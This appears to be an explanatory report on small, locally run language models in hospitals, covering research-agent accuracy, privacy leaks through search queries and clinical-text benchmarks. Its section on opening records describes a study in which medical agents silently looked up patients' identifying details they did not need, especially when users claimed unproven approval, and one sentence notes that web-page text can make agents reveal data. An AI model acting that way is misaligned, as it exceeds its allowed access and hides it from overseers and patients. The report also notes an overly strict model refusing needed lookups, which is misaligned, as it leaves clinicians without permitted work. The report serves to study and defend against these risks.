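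In the clean room, 45% of DR Tulu's conclusions and 73% of o3-deep-research's contained at least one fact that the review contradicts. The larger agent, o3-deep-research, wrote about twice as many facts, which gave it more chances to be wrong, but the share of contradicted facts was similar for both, at 5% and 6%. DR Tulu's main weakness was leaving out facts, because it missed 85% of those in the reference, compared with 69% for o3-deep-research.

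One of o3-deep-research's conclusions was that early open surgery for bleeding in the brain does not significantly improve survival or recovery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Jung and colleagues also read 20 agent logs. In 18, they found mistakes in combining the evidence, such as presenting very uncertain evidence as proof or inventing the size of an effect. In only 6 did they find mistakes in searching for or choosing sources.

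About 93% of DR Tulu's tool calls were searches that return short extracts from papers, and only 0.4% opened a page, compared with 29% for Qwen3.5-9B. DR Tulu also often ignored the required answer format, so the researchers had to pull its conclusion from under headings such as "Summary". They suspect that its training fitted it too closely to its own benchmarks.

Outside the clean room, where agents may read Cochrane reviews, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.389, about the same as Google's AI Overview (0.384). OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522. Alibaba has not published Qwen3.5-9B's training cutoff date, so its training data may have included some of the reviews. A clinician whose question has a recent Cochrane review would do better to read the review than to rely on any of these agents.

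### Which explanations fit?

Small agents fall behind partly because they **store less knowledge**. Without tools, Qwen3.5-9B covered 22% of the reference's facts on SciConBench, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1. After the same SFT, QUEST's 35B model scored 14 points higher on DeepResearch Bench than its 4B model, even though the 35B model activates fewer parameters per token, only about three billion. Its extra stored parameters probably helped, although the two models may differ in other ways. Stored knowledge can't explain why DR Tulu, with 8B parameters, writes better reports than Tongyi DeepResearch, with 30B.

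**Poor use of long texts** is an explanation with less evidence behind it. GPT-5-mini condenses the history for every size of QUEST, so the 2B model never has to handle a very long one, yet it still falls behind. Mid-training, which includes practice at condensing, raised the 35B model's report scores by about 3 points. Dropping details from a summary might hurt reports more than short answers, since a report needs many findings at once, but Xie and colleagues did not test that.

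**Weak planning** shows up clearly in models without research training. When Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B search results and had it write a report straight away, it scored 33.3 on DeepResearch Bench, but it scored only 18.2 when it had to run its own searches in a loop. The loop did improve its score on a test of scientific literature reviews. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) more than made up the loss on DeepResearch Bench, which suggests that a small model can learn to plan from examples. However, DR Tulu's behavior on SciConBench suggests that what a small model learns this way may not transfer to a new kind of task.

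**Training on single answers** is a large part of the reason, but it doesn't explain every result. Search-R1 and ASearcher, two 7B agents trained on short questions with one right answer, scored 9.5 and 7.8 on DeepResearch Bench, lower than Qwen3-8B with no research training. QUEST's results fit this explanation, since its reports got worse after SFT on mostly objective tasks and better after RL that rewarded reports. But WebExplorer, an 8B agent also trained mainly on short answers, scored 36.7. And the 2B and 4B versions of QUEST scored at least 10 points lower than the 9B version, although all three trained on the same mix of reports and objective tasks.

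At 8B or 9B, most of the gap in report scores seems to come from training, while at 2B and 4B size matters more. Nobody has tested whether RL would close the rest of the gap. If mid-training and RL added 12 points, as they did at 35B, the 9B model would reach about 44, close to DR Tulu. The 2B model would reach about 33, still well below Tongyi DeepResearch.

The smallest models might gain less than that. RL needs attempts that earn different rewards, and QUEST gives zero reward to any report that scores below 0.425. The 35B model averaged 0.40 on DeepResearch Bench before RL, so some of its reports probably cleared the threshold. The 2B model averaged 0.21. The training tasks used different references from the benchmark, but most of the 2B model's reports would probably still earn zero. DR Tulu's method avoids this problem by keeping the criteria on which attempts differ, so a team training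 a 2B report writer could start with that method.

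## What data still leaves the hospital when the model is local?

A local model keeps patient records private only if the agent using it doesn't send them elsewhere. Research agents send queries to web search engines, and QUEST also relies on a cloud model to read pages and compress its history. Even an agent with no internet connection can open records that its task doesn't require.

### One question, step by step

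Suppose a doctor in a small town asks QUEST-2B, running on the hospital's own server, whether a pregnant 34-year-old with Erdheim–Chester disease can keep taking the drug vemurafenib. The disease is a very rare condition in which immune cells build up in the body's tissues. The doctor also pastes in a paragraph from the patient's chart. The table follows this made-up question through the default set-up that Xie and colleagues describe.

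| Step | What leaves the hospital | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the question and plans | Nothing | No one |
| It searches the web | "Erdheim–Chester disease vemurafenib pregnancy outcome" | Serper, which sells access to Google results |
| It opens a case report | The page's address | Jina, which fetches web pages |
| A second model reads the page | The page's text and the agent's goal, "find any harm to the baby when the mother took vemurafenib" | GPT-5-mini |
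| A second model compresses the history | The doctor's question, the chart paragraph, the agent's reasoning, and its searches and results so far | GPT-5-mini |
| The model writes the answer | Nothing | No one |

The compression step sends out the most data. GPT-5-mini receives the doctor's messages along with everything the agent has done, so it would get the chart paragraph word for word. The scaffold runs this step only when the context passes a threshold, which was about 16,000 tokens in QUEST's training. A question that takes two or three searches may never reach that threshold, but the doctor can't tell in advance whether it will.

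The search alone could also identify the patient. It contains no name, but there may be only one pregnant woman with the disease in the region, and Serper knows which customer sent the request. QUEST's standing instructions cover the tools and the answer format but don't include a rule against putting private details in searches or goals. In the US, the hospital would need a business associate agreement with every company that received protected health information this way, which is much of the legal work it hoped to avoid by running the model itself.

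QUEST saves search results and pages on the user's own machine. Before contacting Serper, it checks this store for the same or a very similar query and reuses any results it finds. A hospital would start with an empty store, because Xie and colleagues are still checking whether they can legally release theirs. The store would also record what the hospital's doctors had asked about, so it would need the same protection as other patient data.

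### Could local models do the cloud model's jobs?

QUEST's small versions got their published scores with help from GPT-5-mini. The software has separate settings for the model that reads pages and the one that compresses the history, and a hospital could set both to a model on its own server. Xie and colleagues report no test of the small versions in this setup, and nobody else seems to have published one, so the hospital would have to measure the drop in scores itself.

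Page reading is probably easier to move to a local model, since AgentCPM-Explore's agent lost only two points on GAIA when a 14B model replaced GPT-5 as its page reader. Compression is less certain because QUEST's small versions skipped mid-training.

A hospital could also skip compression. Xie and colleagues' online demo has settings that keep the full history, delete all of it when the context grows large, or remove only older tool results, and none of these needs a second model. Deleting the history helped the 35B model on BrowseComp, but an agent that repeats its lookups in new words may send more searches to Serper, because the local store may not recognise them.

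### What search queries reveal

Several harmless-looking searches can reveal a secret when someone reads them together. Researchers call this the mosaic effect. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens to research agents. They wrote 1,001 tasks, most of which mix a company's private documents with public web pages. Each task is a chain of short questions, and the agent needs each answer to look up the next.

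In one example, a private document shows that traffic to a grocer called Lee's Market grew 15% in 2020. The agent searches the web twice for the grocer's traffic growth. It then finds the figure in the document and uses "15%" in a search about something else. Anyone who saw all three searches could guess the grocer's growth rate.

Gurung and colleagues gave only the web searches, in order, to another language model. They counted a run as a leak if that model could at least partly answer a question about the private documents or state a private fact unprompted. The agent was a 4B version of Qwen3, which also read the documents itself, with no cloud model to help:

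| Version of the 4B agent | Whole chain correct | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained to answer correctly | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to answer correctly and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training the agent only to answer correctly made it leak more, partly because it searched about twice as often. The rewards used to train QUEST and the 4B research agents in earlier sections don't account for privacy either, so those agents may behave similarly. Adding a privacy instruction to the untrained agent's prompt reduced leaks only to 25.5%, mostly by making it search less.

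The privacy training worked better because it penalised the particular searches that gave something away. A small classifier estimates the probability P that a set of searches leaks private information. After each round of searching, the training program calculates two penalties:

direct = max(0, P(new searches) − 0.5)

mosaic = max(0, P(earlier and new searches) − max(P(earlier searches), 0.5))

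The agent loses the larger of the direct penalty and the mosaic penalty. Suppose P is 0.30 for the new searches alone, 0.55 for the earlier ones and 0.90 for all of them together. The direct penalty is 0 and the mosaic penalty is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The agent therefore loses 0.35 because the new searches, which look harmless alone, reveal more when combined with the earlier ones. After this training, 17% of its web searches named the company, down from 43%, and fewer contained a percentage.

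These leak rates don't transfer directly to hospitals. The documents came from three invented companies, and the observer saw all the searches from one task on their own, while a real search company would see searches from many of a hospital's doctors mixed together. The rates also depend on the observer. When Claude Opus 4.7 did the guessing and judging on 100 of the tasks, the privacy-trained agent leaked in 14.3% of runs, about twice the rate measured with the usual judge on the same tasks. Still, patient information could easily leak in the same way. If the agent searches for a rare disease and then for a specialist near a small town, the two searches together suggest that someone there has the disease.

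An observer may not need to see the searches to infer what a user asked. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) showed that an internet provider could infer much of it from which sites a local agent visits and when. The paper's countermeasures made this inference 29% less effective on average. With QUEST's default set-up, the provider would mostly see connections to Jina, which fetches the pages. If a hospital fetched the pages itself, Jina would no longer receive their addresses, but the internet provider would see which sites the agent visits.

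### Sending out less

The surest way to keep search queries from leaving the hospital is to search a copy of the literature stored inside it. The US National Library of Medicine lets anyone download PubMed's abstracts in bulk, and downloading all of them reveals nothing about a particular patient. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of research agents, points out that a fixed collection limits what an agent can find and leaves out recent information. Regular updates would help with recent papers, but the copy would still lack many full articles.

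An agent that learned on the open web may also work poorly with an offline collection. The BrowseComp-Plus test has 830 questions, a fixed set of documents and a single search tool. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 35B Qwen3.5 model's score on it because the model kept trying to use tools it no longer had. OpenResearcher, a 30B agent that learned mostly from offline searches, scored 54.8%, while QUEST-30B scored 48.2%, although it did better than OpenResearcher on most other tests. A hospital that plans to run an agent offline should test agents offline before choosing one.

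If searches must leave the hospital, software can rewrite them first. Removing names, dates and places does little harm to medical searches, but *Need to Know* (2026), a study of query rewriting, found that the answer often depends on the sensitive details. In the example, the agent can leave out the patient's age and town, but a search without the disease or the pregnancy would be useless. *GuardianAgentFlow* (2026) separates details that software may send after rewriting from requests that it must hold back even after rewriting. A hospital could put genetic test results in the second group.

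The risk of identifying a patient also grows with repeated visits. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which describes a medical system that combines local and remote models, notes that this risk has to be judged across all of a patient's visits. A rewriter that checks each search separately would miss the combined risk.

Some search designs hide part of the query from the company that owns the collection. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) describes one that works quickly on a million documents. The user's side adds random noise to the numerical version of the query before sending it. Increasing the amount of one kind of noise cut an attacker's score for guessing a text's topic from 0.82 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The method doesn't provide full secrecy. The search company also has to support it, so a hospital can't use it with an ordinary search engine.

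A hospital can also avoid some unnecessary searches. Agents sometimes do better when they try several next steps and keep the best, but each trial sends out real requests. *Seer* (2026) uses a local model to predict what each step would return, so a small agent can compare its options and carry out only the one it chooses.

Blocking is stricter. A firewall can limit the agent's server to a short list of addresses, but it can't tell whether a search to an approved address contains patient data. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built software called GAAP that makes this distinction. It works roughly like this:

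1. The user stores private facts under labels, such as "date of birth", and writes requests using the labels.
2. The agent looks up the facts it needs, and GAAP tracks where each one goes.
3. When the agent tries to send a fact to an outside service, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that service to have it.
4. If the user hasn't decided yet, GAAP pauses the agent and asks, then remembers the answer.

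GAAP enforces fixed rules instead of relying on another model's output, so the agent's mistakes can't override it. In tests, it blocked every attempt to make the agent disclose data, but it lowered the share of tasks agents completed by up to 10%. It treats the user's request as public, so it wouldn't protect a chart paragraph that a doctor pasted in. It also can't determine whether a disclosure is wise, and a busy clinician may approve disclosures without reading the requests.

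### Opening records the task doesn't need

An agent can also misuse patient data without sending any of it out. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, November 2026) tested whether medical agents look up patients' identities when they don't need to. The study used 100 artificial patients, each with a unique marker hidden in their identifying details. It gave five models clinical questions that the agents could answer from de-identified data, along with a tool that returned the identifying details.

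If the model used the tool but the marker didn't appear in its answer, the researchers called it silent access. Someone who read only the answer would never know that the agent had looked. Including some tasks that did need identifying details, the study had 374,000 trials, with four levels of privacy rules and seven ways of wording the request. The table shows results for three models on questions that didn't need the identifying details, averaged over the three stricter levels:

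| Model | Opened the details anyway | Opened them silently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |

Under the same rules, these models opened the details in at most about 1% of trials when users simply asked the question, but in 43% to 76% when users claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved the access. The extra access didn't clearly make the answers more complete.

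GPT-5.5 stopped opening the details once the rules were strict enough, and Claude Opus 4.8 never opened them unnecessarily. But at one level, Claude also failed to open them in 15% of the cases that required them, so a rule that is too strict can stop the agent from doing its job. All five models were far larger than nine billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how often a small model would do this.

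HIPAA's minimum necessary standard still applies when the model is local. As Lee and colleagues explain, it generally requires hospitals to limit their use and disclosure of patient data to what the purpose requires. The standard exempts treatment, and hospitals usually apply it by deciding which records each job needs, without reviewing every request. An agent that opens a patient's home address may not break the rule while helping a doctor treat the patient, but it might during a billing task or a quality review. Lee and colleagues suggest that hospitals hold agents to a stricter standard than the law does and require a reason for each lookup.

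They also tested a gate that checks each request before the tool runs, using requests that DeepSeek V4 Pro had made under the strictest rules. The gate saw the request but no patient data. When DeepSeek checked its own requests, silent access fell from 3.7% of trials to about 0.02%, but the gate wrongly blocked 1.3% of necessary lookups. Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer mistakes as the gate, and a fixed rule based on the type of task made none. A hospital would probably get worse results, because each gate had the same definition of "necessary" that the researchers used to mark the answers.

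For a local agent, the fixed rule also avoids bringing in another company to process the hospital's data, as using a cloud model for the gate would. If a task never needs names or addresses, the hospital can leave the lookup tool out of the agent that does it. The hospital can also record every lookup and its purpose, so staff can check what the agent opened as well as what it wrote.

### Giving the agent an answer instead of a record

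Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, go further and keep the record away from the model that answers the question. Their system handles data from fitness trackers and similar devices, and works in four steps:

1. A planning model turns the question into a structured request. It sees the question and a list of available measurements, but no data.
2. Ordinary software checks whether the user has allowed this agent to have these measurements for this purpose.
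3. Tested code calculates the answer and chooses the least detailed form that still answers the question.
4. The agent receives a summary of at most 400 tokens, and the system keeps a receipt.

Suppose someone asks whether last night's heart rate was unusual. The code compares it with the person's recent readings, the middle half of which fall between 58 and 62 beats a minute. If last night's reading was 65, it is 3 beats above that range. That is three-quarters of the range's width, which the system classes as "moderately above usual". The agent can answer from that phrase without seeing any readings.

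Kodathala and colleagues compared this with putting the whole record in the prompt, using nine models and 100 questions about artificial patients. Accuracy was 14 points higher with their system, but the difference fell to about 7 points when they left out runs that had hit the output limit and a question that happened to favour their system. In the privacy tests, their system leaked in 1 of 300 runs. The agents leaked in 55% of runs when they had the whole record, and in 24% when they could fetch any data through tools.

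The system did less well on a set of health questions written by other researchers. It was better at refusing questions that the data couldn't answer, but it got 50% of the answerable questions right, compared with 56% for models given the whole record. After changes, the two methods tied on new questions, but the system still scored lower when Kodathala and colleagues used the original answer labels. Its code can do only eight kinds of calculation, so it has to refuse some reasonable questions.

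A hospital could use the same approach for laboratory results, for example when a doctor asks whether a patient's kidney function has worsened since March. Free-text notes would be much harder to handle, because no fixed calculation can pick out what matters in them. The planning model also had 70 billion parameters and would take about 35 GB of memory at 4 bits, so a clinic with a laptop would need to test a smaller planner.

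### When colleagues share one agent

Most hospital work involves several people, and an agent that serves a whole team could pass information to the wrong colleague. To measure this risk, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, wrote 265 workplace scenarios and labelled which facts the agent needed for each task and which people could legitimately know them.

One group of scenarios covers hospital discharge. The agent has to find out whether the patient is stable, needs help walking and has support at home. A social worker might confirm the support and mention in passing that the patient's daughter moved back after a divorce. The discharge coordinator needs to know about the support but not the divorce.

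Even leading models couldn't reliably leave out private details or keep them from people who shouldn't see them. Agents were more likely to pass on a private fact when it seemed relevant to the task. Giving each person a separate agent with access only to that person's information reduced these leaks, largely because the agents shared less information, but it made the system less useful. Memory helped agents stick to the facts a task needed, but it exposed more information to the wrong people. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on who could see a fact only 81% of the time, so some of these cases are debatable.

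A small model is unlikely to judge reliably who may see what, so a hospital shouldn't depend on one for this. Hospital record systems already limit access by role. The software around the agent could apply the same limits to its memory, so that the agent never uses something a psychiatrist told it to answer a porter's question.

### Protecting the machine

A small model can run on a laptop, which can be lost or stolen. The device needs disk encryption, a login for each user and regular updates. Its saved chats, search results and agent memory also need protection, because they can contain as much patient data as the chart.

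Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, argue that shrinking a model to fit such a device, by quantizing it or removing some of its parameters, can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests, even when its answers to ordinary questions barely change. They also warn that splitting a model across several devices can expose the text it is processing, and that continued training on local data can make it reveal parts of that data. A hospital's tests should therefore cover safety as well as accuracy.

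Web pages can also contain text that causes an agent to reveal data it can access. The risk is greatest when one agent can both read patient records and reach the internet. A hospital could give those jobs to separate agents and have a doctor or a fixed rule check each question the records agent sends to the web agent.

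## How well do small models handle clinical text?

Small models can find facts that a record plainly states. After training on a few hundred or a thousand local examples, some can also extract specified details from notes or sort patients into categories fairly well. Without that training, models with 8 to 24 billion parameters did badly at most of the tasks a hospital might give them. Medical exam scores are a poor predictor of how well a model will do any of these tasks.

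### Seven tasks at a Swiss hospital

The broadest test on real records comes from the University Hospital of Lausanne. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested six open models on French records, using the three old 24 GB graphics cards described earlier. Llama 3.1 (8B), Falcon3 (10B), Phi4 (14B) and Mistral Small (24B) were general-purpose models, while Meditron3 8B and Meditron3 14B had extra medical training. Each model got instructions but no worked examples, search tool or further training.

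| Task | Test material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact | 500 discharge letters | F1 0.998 |
| Find personal details | 3,687 records | F1 0.34 |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 0.35 |
| Translate into English | 20 discharge letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarise for clinicians | 40 discharge letters | 0.169 out of 1 for word overlap |
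| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | Clinicians dissatisfied with readability |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | Ratings from dissatisfied to neutral |

For the first task, the researchers hid two sentences in half of the letters. One gave a dinosaur's name as Jackson and the other, much further down, gave Jackson's colour as purple. The model had to name the dinosaur's colour. Llama 3.1, one of the two smallest models, reached an F1 of 99.81%, so it could connect two facts across a letter of up to 3,000 words. But a purple dinosaur stands out in a discharge letter, so this task is easier than working out whether a patient still takes warfarin when the letter mentions the drug five times and only one mention records that a doctor stopped it.

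*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests locally hosted open models on more realistic questions. The models were given the complete records of 183 breast cancer patients and people being screened for the disease, and their answers were compared with 1,664 expert answers. The paper concludes that such models can accurately find facts about a patient but still need careful validation and human oversight. This is encouraging for local models, but it doesn't show how small a model can be and still do the task accurately.

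The models did much worse at finding personal details, such as names, dates and addresses, which a hospital has to remove before it can share notes for research. Four of the six models scored 0.33 or 0.34 overall, and five found no names at all. The exception, Mistral Small, scored 0.84 on names but only 0.11 on dates. Meditron3 8B scored zero on every type of detail because it always answered "John Doe" when asked for the name in a record. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught it to avoid real names.

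A specialised model scored far higher, at 0.94. It was a version of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of language model that labels words in a text instead of writing new text, and it was trained on 3,010 labelled documents from the same hospital. But it scored only 0.79 on addresses, so a person would still need to check its output before notes leave the hospital.

Translation was the most encouraging of the harder tasks. Clinicians were satisfied with the English translations by Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small, and found invented information in at most one of 20 letters from each. They found it in 11 of 20 from Meditron3 14B. The automatic measure comparing the meaning of the two texts ranked Phi4 first, but the clinicians rated Phi4 only neutral. Some of the letters came from surgery and were fairly simple, so the models might do worse on long letters from internal medicine.

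The word-overlap score for summaries is weak evidence because it also penalizes good paraphrases, and no clinician rated the summaries. The ratings on the last two tasks are more informative. Clinicians were dissatisfied with the readability of the patient letters and very dissatisfied with their tone, although they rated the accuracy of the diagnoses in the letters neutral or better. On diagnosis and treatment, they did not rate any model "satisfied" on any criterion. Mistral Small did not do clearly better than Llama 3.1, despite having three times as many parameters.

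### Would other models or methods do better?

Models have improved a lot since those tested in the Lausanne study, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer small models probably do better, but the study can't show by how much. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B scored 84.1% on a test of general diagnosis, about the same as the proprietary GPT-5-mini at 84.5%. A 27B version scored 80.2%. But those two Qwen models are three or four times the size of a 9B model.

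The Lausanne researchers also didn't test a large model on the same records, so they can't say how much of the failure comes from the models' small size. They note that in earlier studies, GPT-4 invented facts or left out critical details in about 40% of discharge summaries. Some of the Lausanne tests were also very small. The researchers argue that serious errors in ten cases are enough to show that a model is unsafe, which is reasonable for a model that would advise on treatment, but ten cases are too few to rank six models.

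The choice between training a model and prompting it probably matters more than any of this. The RoBERTa result compares a model trained on the hospital's documents with models that were only prompted. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) found a similar gap on a different task, deciding whether the outcome a clinical trial reported was the one it had planned to measure. Three prompted 7B models voting together scored an F1 of 0.78. Earlier researchers had reported 0.87 to 0.90 for trained BERT models, which are close relatives of RoBERTa, but on a test that duplicates made easier. Prompted models are also sensitive to changes in their instructions. When Ajdovec and colleagues told the models to reject partly reported outcomes, the share of true matches that Llama 3 8B found fell from 58% to 33%.

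### Training on a hospital's own notes

Chuang and colleagues combined better prompts with training for one of the models that performed poorly in Lausanne. The model had to find 19 kinds of detail in dental notes, such as medications, allergies and the stage of gum disease. Four dentists labelled 200 notes for training, and the team kept another 1,000 for the final test.

Each model wrote its own prompts, so no outside model saw any patient text. The process had four steps:

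1. The model reads labelled sentences and writes 20 candidate prompts for each kind of detail, checking and revising them as it goes.
2. Software keeps the best few prompts, usually three.
3. For each new sentence, the prompts vote on whether it contains the detail.
4. If most vote yes, every prompt extracts the detail and the software merges the results.

The team then trained the models in two stages, first with SFT on the dentists' labels and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which pairs each of a model's mistakes with the correct answer and trains the model to prefer the correct one. Both stages kept the original parameters fixed at 4-bit precision and trained only a small set of added ones, which takes much less memory.

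| Model | F1 with its own prompts | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.620 | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.780 | 0.730 | 0.864 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the models find more details but also report many that weren't there. Qwen2.5 7B's recall rose from 0.71 to 0.82, while its precision fell from 0.74 to 0.57. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised its precision to 0.93 but lowered its recall back to 0.71. Gemma 2 9B reported almost nothing after DPO, so a hospital has to test a model again after each stage of training.

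The remaining errors mostly involved context. The two best models sometimes confused a patient's illness with a relative's, or a drug allergy with current use of the drug. They also had trouble with abbreviations and broken sentences. Splitting the notes into single sentences made these errors worse, because the clue was sometimes in the previous line. The labels aren't perfect either, since the dentists agreed on only 62% of details in the first round measured and 85% in the last.

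The study also offers an easy way to choose a model. Chuang and colleagues ranked ten models by how well each model's own prompts worked on held-back sentences from the 200 training notes. This ranking agreed closely with the ranking on the 1,000 test notes (Kendall's tau of 0.82). Public leaderboard scores, available for eight of the models, agreed less well with the test ranking, at 0.64 for a general knowledge test and 0.57 for a test of following instructions.

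### Emergency patients

*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) compares eight models of 1B to 8B parameters with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small models were trained on about 1,250 past cases from one American database and tested on about 420 others. Claude had no training on these cases. Triage means assigning each patient a level from 1 to 5, where 1 is for someone who needs immediate life-saving treatment. For referral and diagnosis, the model gave three suggestions, and an answer counts as correct in the table if at least one was right.

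| Task | Best small model, untrained | Best small model, trained | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact triage level | 53.6% | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Specialist referral | 76.4% | 87.0% | 85.3% |
| Diagnosis | 63.6% | 74.0% | 84.1% |

The small models' leads on triage and referral could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about two points. The referral result has another weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers that the small models learned from. The small models clearly trail on diagnosis, where size also matters more. After training, a 1B model did as well as the 7B and 8B models on triage, but its best diagnosis score was 54.5%.

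Overall accuracy hides the errors that matter most in triage. Of the 33 patients at level 1, the most urgent, a trained 7B model identified 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified none. Both put most of these patients at level 2. Zhang and colleagues also report a more lenient score that accepts answers one step too urgent, except that level 1 must be exact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.5% on it and the best small model 80.6%. But 46% of the patients in the dataset were at level 2 and 45% at level 3, so a program that answered "2" for everyone would have scored about 91%.

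### Adding a medical model

Another option is to give part of the job to a model that already has medical training. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) does this for acronyms, which can be dangerous in notes. For example, "CA" can mean cancer or cardiac arrest, and the paper cites a case in which a clinician confused the two and started resuscitation.

In one study, researchers ran models with 2B to 10B parameters on an Apple computer. General models spotted acronyms with up to 98.8% accuracy, but their best score for giving the full term was only about 0.655. When a general model passed the acronym to a model with medical training, the score rose to about 0.81.

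That gain is probably an overestimate. The two scores come from different sets of sentences. The medical models also received the correct acronym from the test data, while the models in the first test had to find it themselves. And the text came from abstracts of published papers, which are much tidier than clinical notes.

The test may also be fairly easy. A list of each acronym's most common meaning, drawn from the test's own answers, would have been right about 90% of the time on the larger set of sentences. No hospital has such a list ready-made, but one built from its own notes would be a sensible alternative to try before installing two models.

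Aithal and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, and some reported 98% confidence in completely wrong answers. A hospital therefore can't use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers a person should check.

### A 4B model that matches a 27B one on exams

Training a small model on medicine in general can raise its exam scores a great deal. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, describe a 1.7B and a 4B model that Tether, a company best known for its digital currency, released for laptops and phones. Both start from Alibaba's Qwen3. Their training had four stages:

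1. SFT on about 10 million questions in biology, medicine and health, with answers written by Baichuan-M3-235B, a much larger medical model.
2. SFT on about 139,000 questions from public medical question sets, again with answers by the larger model.
3. RL on about 16,000 questions that the model could already answer at least some of the time.
4. RL on a few thousand questions, two-thirds of which the model had got wrong in all five attempts.

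The reward in the RL stages discourages long answers. A correct answer with reasoning earns 1, a correct answer without reasoning 0.5, and a wrong answer with reasoning 0.1. Once an answer passes 2,048 tokens, the program subtracts a penalty:

penalty = (length − 2,048) ÷ 2,048

A correct, reasoned answer of 3,072 tokens therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After training, the 4B model's answers averaged 909 tokens, compared with 2,953 for the model it started from. Quantized to 4 bits, the trained model took about 9 seconds per question on a recent Apple laptop chip and 105 seconds on a phone.

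Vitabile and colleagues compared the models with Google's MedGemma on seven sets of exam-style questions. They also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations in which a judge model scores the replies against criteria written by doctors. HealthBench Hard is its most difficult part.

| Model | Average of seven exams | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy 4B | 70.5 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
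| MedGemma 27B | 70.0 | 65.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, before medical training | 63.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 |
| MedPsy 1.7B | 62.6 | 70.3 | 54.3 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 51.2 | 54.0 | 29.7 |

MedPsy and MedGemma 27B tie on the exams, with MedGemma ahead on four of the seven sets. MedPsy was also trained on training questions from three of those sets, although removing the test questions that overlapped with its training data did not change the ranking. On HealthBench, MedPsy kept its lead with three different judges, but the scores varied by judge. The strictest gave MedPsy 4B only 28.7 on the hard part, against 13.0 for MedGemma 27B.

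MedPsy 4B also beat MedGemma 27B at answering questions about clinical documents of 5,000 to 7,000 words. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to reading a medical record. Vitabile and colleagues trained the models mostly on English text and warn against using them for diagnosis or treatment without a doctor.

### Why exam scores mislead

Exam scores can be a poor guide to how well a model does hospital work. Meditron3 8B averaged 57.5% on the same seven exams, ahead of MedGemma 1.5 4B, but it was the model that answered "John Doe" in Lausanne. Llama 3.1, the general model that Meditron3 8B is built on, beat it on all three tasks that involved finding information in records. The Lausanne researchers suspect that the medical training damaged general skills, such as working in French or following instructions.

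Exam questions are also easier to work with than patient records. A question describes one patient in a paragraph, includes the facts that matter and lists the possible answers, while a record has no list of options and the fact that matters may be in a note from three years ago. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 60 + 40 ÷ 4 = 70% on average. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of exam questions to make guessing and other shortcuts harder. They found little evidence that the models had seen the questions before, but still concluded that standard scores don't reliably reflect medical competence.

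*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) adds that exam questions usually concern a single moment, whereas care goes on for days or years. A doctor orders a test, sees the result and changes the plan.

The most direct evidence comes from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which tested ten models on 1,536 Chinese-language items written by doctors. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. They averaged 0.77 at picking out the relevant facts about the patient, but only about 0.16 at matching those facts to the right evidence and at making a recommendation. Judging by these results, more medical knowledge alone won't make a model good at advising on a particular patient. The agents tested on SciConBench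 had a similar weakness when they combined the results of several studies.

### Which tasks does the evidence support?

| Task for a model of about 9B or less | Evidence | Reasonable use now |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a plainly stated fact in a letter | Strong on planted facts, thinner on real questions | Yes, with a link to the passage |
| Extracting chosen details after local training | F1 of about 0.8 on dental notes | Research and quality audits |
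| Translating letters | Good ratings on 20 letters | First drafts that a bilingual clinician checks |
| Expanding acronyms | Promising, but not tested on notes | Trial only |
| Triage after local training | Level with a larger model, but missed most level 1 patients | Trial only, beside a nurse |
| Removing personal details by prompting | Poor | No, a trained labelling model is better |
| Summaries and letters for patients | Poor or weak | No |
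| Diagnosis and treatment advice | Poor in Lausanne, behind larger models elsewhere | No |

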